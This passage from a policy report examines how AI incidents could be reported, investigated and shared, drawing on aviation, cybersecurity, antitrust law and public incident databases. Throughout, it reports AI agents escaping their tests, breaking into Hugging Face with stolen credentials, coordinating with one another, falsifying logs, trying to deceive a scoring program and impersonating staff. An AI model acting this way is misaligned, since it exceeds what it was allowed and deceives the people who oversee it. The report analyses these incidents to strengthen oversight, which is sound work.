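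Compulsory investigation needs a threshold, however. Anthropic alone reported dozens of minor unauthorised actions in October, and no public body could send a team to examine each one. Whether an event is "sufficiently serious" could depend on what it reveals as well as on the damage it causes. Agents that falsify their logs without harming anyone would then deserve an inquiry sooner than an agent that breaks an expensive machine through an ordinary software fault.

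Tracing agents is technically difficult. A developer could give each agent a digital credential that identifies its owner, but an agent that escapes may stop presenting it or use stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Investigators would then have to match the victim's records with the developer's, if the developer kept any.

The AI company TinyFish points out that the proposed rules on which data to preserve also determine which events investigators can see. It says more than 120 organisations support SAFE, an incident-reporting framework that lists nine categories of evidence to preserve, including prompts, calls to software tools, agents' permissions and decisions by human approvers. Without records of the messages between agents, for example, nobody could have reconstructed the coordination behind the Hugging Face attack. Regulators would need to revise the list as agents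 change.

### Choices that nine other industries have made

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares American reporting systems in nine fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The comparison covers seven features, including who reports, to whom, and what happens afterwards. Wei and Heim were both affiliated with GovAI and the research institute RAND, so their support for near-miss reporting is not entirely independent of Kara's.

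Wei and Heim's most important finding is that few systems manage both learning, so that others avoid the same failure, and accountability, so that someone answers for the harm. The two aims call for opposite designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that fines it for them. If the agency promises never to punish anyone, though, it cannot hold a negligent company responsible. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Jason Healey reaches a related conclusion about cyberattacks in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026), where he argues that policymakers should tie each reporting rule to a public purpose before they try to harmonise the rules.

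The choice between compulsory and voluntary reporting depends partly on who can detect an incident. Compulsory reporting suits serious events that a law can define and a regulator can hope to detect, but only insiders notice near misses and oddities, so voluntary channels suit those better. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that governments have both, along with a third channel for the public, and that the reports go to an independent outside body.

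Reporters can be named, confidential or anonymous. In a confidential system, the recipient knows the reporter's identity but does not reveal it, so an investigator can ask further questions. Anonymity protects reporters more but makes follow-up difficult, and it may not hide a developer's identity when there are so few frontier developers. A published report that "a developer" lost control of 1,200 agents in a hacking test would not have hidden OpenAI's identity for long.

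Reports can go to a regulator, which can order changes, or to a neutral body, to which people may disclose more. The number of sources also matters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, cited by Wei and Heim, found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%. A system for AI that accepted reports only from developers would miss what their employees, cloud providers and test suppliers know. Irregular, which built tests for several developers, might have noticed that their incidents were connected before any of the developers did.

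### Aviation's separate bodies

American aviation adopted its present system after one airline's warning failed to reach a competitor. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA.

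In 1975 the FAA set up a voluntary programme for reporting hazards. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports and issues hazard alerts. It also sends the pilot proof of filing.

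If the FAA later finds that a pilot with that proof broke a rule, it will normally impose no fine or suspension, provided that the pilot filed within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately, and its investigators can demand records and examine wreckage. They invite the airline and the manufacturer to contribute technical knowledge, but the board alone determines the probable cause, and it publishes its findings. The board can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them compulsory. The board can also criticise the FAA's own rules and conduct.

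A pilot therefore knows that a near-miss report will not go straight to an enforcement office, and an airline cannot refuse or limit the public inquiry that follows a crash. In autumn 2026, the American arrangements for AI still mixed these roles. The White House task force demanded reports while one of its chairs ran the FTC, which was investigating two of the companies most likely to file them. NIST, which does not regulate AI companies, could take on NASA's role, but no federal body had the NTSB's.

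An essay from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, attributes aviation's "extraordinary safety record" largely to the systematic study of past failures, while warning that AI differs in important respects. A crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent can enter a company's systems without the victim or the developer noticing, so there may be nothing to investigate unless someone searches old logs. Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI because there are fewer potential reporters. NASA can conceal one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands, but a description of an unusual model can reveal who developed it.

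Aviation shows that competitors can learn from each other's errors through an intermediary without trusting each other. The system was created only after 92 people died, although information that could have prevented their deaths already existed.

### The case for and against a safe harbour

The aviation rule for pilots is a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one for AI developers because they are reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. The safe harbour would protect them from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system.

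The main argument for a safe harbour is that the most useful facts are also the most incriminating, as OpenAI found when California sued. If other companies' lawyers respond by keeping internal reviews short and vague, engineers, investigators and rival developers all lose information, including about events that no regulator would have discovered. A safe harbour is most valuable for near misses that would otherwise stay hidden, because the government gives up little by promising not to punish what it would never have found.

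But the same promise can protect a careless company. A developer could ignore alarms, let its agents break into a hospital, and then file a prompt and candid report to escape the consequences. The hospital might have a weaker claim to compensation, and prosecutors might lose their best evidence.

A made-up calculation shows how the protection could reduce care before an incident as well. Suppose that a precaution costs *k*, that it lowers the probability of an incident by *r*, and that an incident would cost the developer *L*. A developer that counts only its own costs will take the precaution if

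*k* < *r* × *L*

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and lowers the probability of an incident by ten percentage points, and the incident would cost the developer $100 million. The precaution is then worth $10 million to the developer, which will pay for it. If a safe harbour reduces the developer's cost from the incident to $40 million without changing the harm to other people, the precaution is worth only $4 million to the developer, which will skip it.

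The result depends on what the safe harbour covers. Immunity for the incident itself would greatly reduce *L*. A rule that only keeps the report out of court would reduce it much less, because a victim could still prove negligence from logs, emails and witnesses. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure takes the narrower approach. Plaintiffs cannot use the company's report to the government as evidence, but they can still seek records that the company did not create solely for that report. The NTSB's conclusions are likewise inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can use the underlying facts.

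Aviation's conditions would exclude many of the worst cases. If developers received protection only for promptly reporting inadvertent events that caused no serious harm, the wiki posts and visa forms might qualify, but the Hugging Face break-in would not. Repeated use should also be limited, so that a company with OpenAI's record of more than 80 losses of control could not claim protection each time.

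The narrow version seems the better one to try first, and Kara recommends only a pilot. Some companies would still be too nervous to report, but legislators can extend protection more easily than they can restore a victim's lost claim. An American statute cannot bind a European regulator or a Chinese court, so a developer that expects its report to cross a border would need a promise from each government that receives it.

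### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Members of Congress had proposed both stronger security and new investigative bodies. In *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, Sabin (2026) reported in early September on a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would create security standards for companies, so it addresses preventing incidents more than investigating them.

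Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, went further towards the NTSB model with a bill to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill followed in November after a series of technology outages. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this bill would set up a review board for cybersecurity and AI, add safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers.

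A board can improve on METR's inquiry only if it can demand records and choose its own questions. It also needs to learn about incidents that never reach the press, which requires either a reporting duty or a trusted voluntary channel. The reports that OpenAI asked Congress to require would provide part of this information.

The United States recently tried a weaker design. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2022, published detailed inquiries into major hacks but had no power to compel testimony or documents. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. If an administration can remove a board's members at will, the board is independent of the developers but not of the government, and a foreign rival would have reason to doubt findings that suited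 Washington.

Some legislators doubted that they needed a new law, suggesting at a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December that existing legislation might already provide suitable ways to enforce rules on AI (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Existing law lets officials punish developers, as California and the FTC were trying to do, but it does much less to establish what caused an incident and share that with other developers. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

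## Private sharing between competing companies in the Frontier Model Forum

Six American companies can already warn one another about dangers in their AI models through the Frontier Model Forum, without telling a regulator or the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Private warnings could spread lessons faster than a new law or federal board, but the Forum has published very little about what its members have told each other.

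### What the members agreed to share

All the members had signed the agreement by 28 March 2025, the date of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data;
- threats from people trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
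- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, acting autonomously or helping to build a biological weapon.

Incidents have no category of their own. The Hugging Face break-in would fit under capabilities of concern, because the agents showed that they could hack and coordinate without human help. Their attempts to deceive a scoring program are harder to place, because they reflect the agents' tendencies more than their abilities. The weaknesses category may be broad enough to include these attempts, but a cautious lawyer could doubt it.

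Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. They may not use a rival's warning to make their own models more capable. Safety uses and capability uses can be hard to separate, because an account of how agents coordinated an escape might also help a company build agents that coordinate better.

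### Near misses and the Forum's May 2026 brief

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum argued that people wrongly treat three activities as interchangeable. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose. The examples in the last row come from events that summer.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
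|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ideally before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets a set definition, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who informs whom | Companies, researchers and governments inform one another | A company informs an authority | The company's own teams work with those affected |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
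| Example | Anthropic could have warned Meta and Google about a faulty test set-up | OpenAI notified the EU's authorities of the break-in | OpenAI shut down its unreleased model |

The Forum would keep the sharing of most near misses voluntary. It argues that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries gives this some support, because only insiders notice most near misses. But the Forum gets its funding from companies that a wider duty would bind, and GovAI's Zaheed Kara reached the opposite conclusion. Sharing near misses only through the Forum would let six companies learn from them but exclude governments, smaller developers and foreign rivals.

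### Where a warning can stop

Meta and Google could have used an early warning about the open internet connection that Anthropic found on 24 July 2026 in tests from their shared supplier, Irregular. None of the companies appears to have said whether Anthropic warned the other two through the Forum before it published six days later. Such a warning would have had to get past six obstacles:

1. **Recognition.** Someone has to see that a finding matters. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert of 27 June, as Axios reported.
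2. **Legal review.** Lawyers would ask whether the agreement covers a supplier's mistake and whether the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that slow reviews deter busy researchers from even asking for permission.
3. **Antitrust law.** If Meta and Google responded by dropping Irregular, the supplier might accuse the three competitors of organising a boycott.
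4. **Trade secrets.** Anthropic could mention the open connection without giving much away. Evidence of its models' biased reasoning would reveal more, including how an unreleased research model behaves.
5. **Fear of revealing a weakness.** Competitors would learn that Anthropic had missed three break-ins. The Forum concedes that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.
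6. **Use at the other end.** The warning has to reach the people who run the tests, with enough context for them to act on it.

If, hypothetically, each obstacle stopped one warning in five, only about a quarter would get through. In this case, a failed warning would have done little harm because Anthropic soon made the information public. Private sharing is more valuable for findings that a company would never publish, but telling a competitor about a dangerous capability also reveals the company's progress and could make the competitor race harder.

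### Why antitrust law worries the companies

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A bare warning about a flaw is probably legal, but lawyers worry that the same conversation could reveal a company's release plans or lead to a joint decision to hold back a product, which could look like an agreement to restrict output. Courts condemn some agreements of that kind without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but Just Security argues that public safety is a weak justification even under that rule.

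Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. A company can still ask either agency for an opinion, but the answer often takes months.

At a House hearing in June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meserole has also given the best public evidence that legal fears restrict what members discuss. Members had talked cautiously about how to identify adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities, but Just Security quotes Meserole as saying they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". But distillation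 threatens the members' revenue as well as safety, so a joint response to it carries more antitrust risk than a warning about an escaped agent.

OpenAI is less worried about antitrust law. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The need for a waiver was still under debate in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already allows safety cooperation or whether companies need special protection.

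### The cybersecurity precedent and the proposed exemption

Cybersecurity had the same problem a decade earlier. Banks, electricity companies and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A bank that detects an attack can send its centre technical traces, such as the address of the attacker's server, and the centre passes them to other banks to help them block the attack. Some companies hesitated to share because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that the law should not prevent legitimate sharing, and in December 2015 Congress wrote an explicit exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Just Security suggests that the exemption may have done more to reassure companies than to change what was legal.

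The 2015 law does not cover the new risks from AI models. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026 by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would extend the law's approach to them. The bill lists six types of risk, one of which is an AI system that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify.

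The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a listed risk, or that agree to delay or limit a model. They would have to act in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons, and prove this if someone sued. A company that receives information would need internal controls to prevent the information from being used for other purposes. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal.

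The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action". But the bill requires notice only when companies agree to a delay or limit, so an engineer could send a rival an urgent warning without waiting for the government.

Google backs the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). In a statement released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that with legal protection companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". Companies would still have other excuses, because the bill does not protect them from other kinds of lawsuit or require them to share.

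ISACs are also an imperfect model for sharing AI incidents. A bank that reports the address of a hostile server reveals little about itself, but when an AI agent escapes, the attacker is the developer's own product, and the developer must describe that product's faults to give an honest warning. Legal certainty alone may therefore achieve less for AI than it did for cybersecurity.

Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version of the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but in September Claims Journal rated the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 as slim. The politics became harder in October, when the Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called the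 request an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A company that wants only to exchange warnings now has to distinguish that from a joint slowdown.

### Has the sharing changed anything?

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that this sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account names a flaw, the company that found it or the company that fixed it.

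The members' clearest public joint product is a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a score that combines how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, compares the framework to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Shared scores would help a company decide which of a rival's warnings to deal with first. But the scale covers people who defeat a model's safeguards, not an agent that breaks out unprompted.

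There is no public evidence that members shared information about the 2026 incidents through the Forum. As of September, the Forum's *Publications* listed nothing about the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's update of 29 July named METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike as outside helpers, but not the Forum. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests no useful private warning had come earlier. OpenAI had not understood its own warning signs by then, so it may have had little to pass on. Members could also have exchanged details in late July without saying so publicly.

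The Forum has not published the full agreement, the number of warnings, or how many came from each member, so outsiders cannot judge the scheme or tell whether a particular member shares everything or nothing. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not establish how the agreement would be enforced, "if at all". The commenter still saw an advantage in privacy, since a company's lawyers and press officers might let rivals see research that they would never release to the public.

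Members could have many incidents to share. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September, according to Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Each year, the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how long each took to arrive and how many led to a fix, without describing any of the flaws. This would give outsiders some idea of whether the arrangement works.

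### A government clearing house: the 2024 proposal

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), would have made the government the intermediary. It applied a cybersecurity practice to AI abilities that can serve both attack and defence. In that practice, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing.

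A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, would send evidence of a dangerous AI ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", including government agencies and other AI companies, before the public learned of them. In one hypothetical example, a developer discovers a new hacking ability before releasing a model, and the government and developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

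The proposal would avoid some of the Forum's problems, because competitors would not need to contact each other directly, and small companies and independent researchers could take part. It concerned dangerous abilities more than incidents, but developers often discover such abilities through incidents. Its main weakness is that companies may tell a government less than they would tell each other, especially when other agencies are investigating them.

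Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order whose reporting requirement the proposal would have strengthened. Parts of the idea exist separately. Meserole says many developers have voluntary one-to-one channels with the government. A later executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before new frontier models are released. These arrangements inform officials, but they do not ensure that a competitor with the same weakness hears about it. O'Brien and colleagues also suggested the Forum as one of several bodies that could develop a common language for ranking reports, and the jailbreak scale provides a small part of that language.

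### The developers outside

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any startup or smaller company, as Just Security notes. The French company Mistral and all Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Tencent, are also outside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral. The Forum's warnings therefore do not reach some of the developers that may need them most.

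The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier companies, and repeated the aim in May. Forum members Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to launch a smaller group, a safety standards body without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Chinese developers would be much harder to admit than SpaceXAI or Mistral. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling American models, so those developers are among the threats members want to discuss. The first risk listed in the U.S. Senate bill is the theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China and three other countries. Export controls might also prevent a member from sending technical details to China. For now, Chinese developers can learn from the Forum only what it publishes.

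## What outsiders can learn from public incident databases

People without access to AI laboratories or to the private warnings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange can search several public databases of AI incidents. These databases are good evidence that certain harms have happened, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen or which developer is safer.

### Four public records

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or company statement about an event, and human editors write a short numbered entry and attach all the reports to it. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event in which someone suffered harm or nearly did. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They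 record allegations but do not judge whether they are true.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, though the actual count differs slightly because editors merge duplicates.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a much larger, mostly automated record called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 18,935 by 10 November, growing by roughly 23 a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles daily and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these events into incidents (which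 caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news.

In November, the hazards listed by the OECD monitor included a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. In September, they included the pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. The OECD accurately describes the monitor as tracking "media discourse", so its total is not a count of accidents.

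The third record is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), which also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers events that caused or could have caused harm, but only if the event "becomes public".

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. Because it collects no incidents of its own, it cannot independently confirm a pattern found in the database.

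### Which risks the records cover well

Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 entries. Its editor Daniel Atherton grouped them by theme, as Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains:

| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
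| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy breaches and other fake images or voices | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents, hacking and operational misuse | 11 |
| Policing, military and other public-sector uses | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Most harms in public incident databases have a witness outside the AI company. A mother who pays a ransom after hearing her daughter's cloned voice can go to the police. A judge who finds invented cases in a lawyer's brief writes a public order, and bystanders can see a robotaxi block an ambulance. Outsiders can therefore be confident that AI-assisted fraud, fabricated legal citations and robotaxi collisions have all happened many times.

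Public incident databases barely cover failures inside developers, including those during testing. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents happened before the AI system's release. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged in 2026 all happened during tests.

A database built on press reports will include an event inside a company only if an employee notices it, someone tells an outsider, a journalist or official publishes it, and an editor or a language model selects it for inclusion. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI had more than fifty losses of control that it had not disclosed. No database that relies on public documents could have included them.

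Some events would not qualify for the database even if a developer published them. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures confined to testing. They count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. An agent that broke its limits inside its developer's own network would be a control incident under the US guidance of October 2026, but the editors would probably leave it out. These rules suit a database of harm, but they exclude many early warnings.

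The records are also poor at showing slow or widely spread harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate. They add that companies may be unable to detect these harms without reports from the people affected.

Geography and language also skew incident counts. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, because reports of AI-generated election videos there led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. Another country may look safe only because nobody has searched its press. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters like Kosovo's as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company.

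Entry dates can also mislead. An OECD entry dated 10 November 2026 classes Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident, because an OpenAI agent had breached a government health website in June. Anyone counting incidents by month would put the June breach in November. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, although it also tries to merge similar entries. A story such as the Hugging Face break-in, which produced news for four months, could easily be counted more than once.

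### What one good report can establish

A single well-documented incident proves that a type of failure is possible, and a report on it can also describe the conditions in which the failure happened and identify the safeguard that did not work. Anthropic's July report did all three by describing the attacks, the false instruction that the models were offline, and the missing barrier to the internet. A rival can act on this information without knowing how common such failures are.

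Finding the cause takes more evidence. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell and colleagues that traces an agent's failure to the system itself (such as its training data), its surroundings (such as the tools it could use), and its errors of reasoning (such as misreading a request). Investigators need activity logs to tell which of these applied, and journalists seldom have them.

Even a careful report may not identify the developer. Entry 1828 in the AI Incident Database concerns agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was running in late October 2026. The agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Trajectory told Epoch that they ran on publicly available frontier models, but Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved. Readers learn that released models can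 behave this way during an outside firm's test and that testing firms need better barriers, but they cannot add the incident to any developer's total.

The lack of a report is weak evidence that no incident occurred. Abraham and colleagues call the earliest stage of a risk "No Evidenced Occurrence" and stress that the lack of evidence may reflect poor detection rather than safety.

### Why counts mislead

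Frequency and trends require many reports that are comparable with each other. Abraham and colleagues identify three things that determine how many incidents a public database contains, and their relationship is roughly

*published incidents* = *incidents per unit of use* × *amount of use* × *share that becomes public*

If the number of entries in a public incident database doubles, outsiders can't tell from the count alone whether the technology has become more dangerous, people are using it more, or journalists have become more interested in it.

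Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a press-based record against a better one. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't comply. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state received reports of up to 22 collisions.

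The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to incidents that are rare and under control. The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

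Part of the mismatch is unsurprising, because the database also includes Tesla crashes and events outside California, while the state's reports include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Selective news coverage is a constant problem for readers of the database, since a fatal crash can attract far more attention than a month of minor ones.

Dividing by mileage also changed the apparent trend. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million miles seemed to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that the cars became safer, but it shows why a flat count is not evidence that they didn't.

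Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know an industry should interpret the data, much as public health officials combine incomplete case counts with other knowledge to declare the phase of an epidemic. The researchers read the individual reports and identified three events that marked changes in risk on California's roads: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion by 2022, and the 2023 accident after which Cruise left the market. The approach is promising, but this was a weak test of it because the researchers already knew the industry's history. One of them, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote the database's editorial guide.

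Informal judgements can gain more authority than they deserve. In early 2026 a blog post from the database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* described the post as a "study" in a headline.

### An invented comparison of two developers

In a hypothetical year, Developer A has 50 incidents, detects 80% of them and discloses 90% of those it detects. Developer B has 200 incidents, detects 20% of them and discloses half of those it detects.

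| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 200 |
| Incidents the developer detected | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents the public can see | 36 | 20 |

Company B looks safer to the public, although it had four times as many incidents as the other company. B's managers may believe the two companies are equally safe, because each detected 40 incidents.

Better monitoring can also make a developer's safety record look worse. Suppose that B improves its monitoring the next year and detects 80% of its incidents, while everything else stays the same. It now detects 160 incidents and publishes 80. Newspapers would report that incidents at B had quadrupled, when B had only detected more of them. A developer that expects to be judged by its published total therefore has a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents.

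The same problem affects rival states. A Chinese official who finds more incidents reported at American laboratories than at Chinese ones may conclude that Americans are reckless, when some of the difference comes from greater openness. Mutual disclosure could increase suspicion of whichever side discloses more, unless each side knows how the other detects incidents and chooses which to disclose.

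### What would repair the comparison

Incident reports need common definitions. If one party counts every unauthorised form that a model submits and another counts a whole week of them as one episode, their totals measure different things. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a standard set of questions for the OECD. It reduces 88 possible criteria from four existing systems to 29, keeping those that appeared in at least three of the systems and adding some essential details that the shared criteria missed. The criteria cover the date and description of the incident, the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI system's data, model and task.

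The framework suits rivals because it leaves each country free to decide how to respond under its own law. Perset and colleagues intend it for compulsory and voluntary reports, and the OECD plans to let people submit reports directly to its monitor. China is not an OECD member, but a Chinese agency could use the same criteria. But only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, so two countries could both follow the framework and still leave out the details needed to compare their reports.

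People who answer the same questions about an incident may still classify it differently. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, which statisticians usually call "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, but the reviewers had the same instructions and documents, which rival governments would not. Even a simple question can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form has a field for an incident's end date but does not define whether that is when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

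Dividing incident counts by use helps outsiders compare developers only if detection and disclosure are also comparable. Suppose that developer A's agents completed 10 million tasks during the year and had 50 incidents, while developer B's completed 100 million and had 200. A had five incidents per million tasks and B had two, so B was safer per task even though it had more incidents. If only 36 of A's incidents and 20 of B's were published, the published rates would be 3.6 and 0.2, which would greatly exaggerate B's advantage.

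AI has no obvious unit of use equivalent to the mile driven. A reply from a chatbot and a week of work by an agent with access to a company's servers carry very different risks, so a count of "tasks" would need categories. In their study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Frontier developers can measure use more directly because they know how long their agents run and what access those agents have. Like California's robotaxi companies, they are also few and easy to identify, so a government could require the figures from all of them.

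An auditor could examine a random sample of B's logs and compare the incidents in it with those that B's monitoring had flagged. If the sample contains ten incidents and B had flagged two of them, B's monitoring probably detects around 20% of incidents. The 40 incidents B detected would then suggest a total of about 200. The auditor could also compare B's internal list of 40 with the 20 it published.

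A small audit would leave a lot of doubt. If a developer had detected two of the ten incidents in the audit, the usual 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 3% to 56%, so the true total number of incidents could be from about 70 to 1,600. Auditors would need to find many more incidents before they could rank developers with similar records, although a small sample might expose a company that detects almost nothing.

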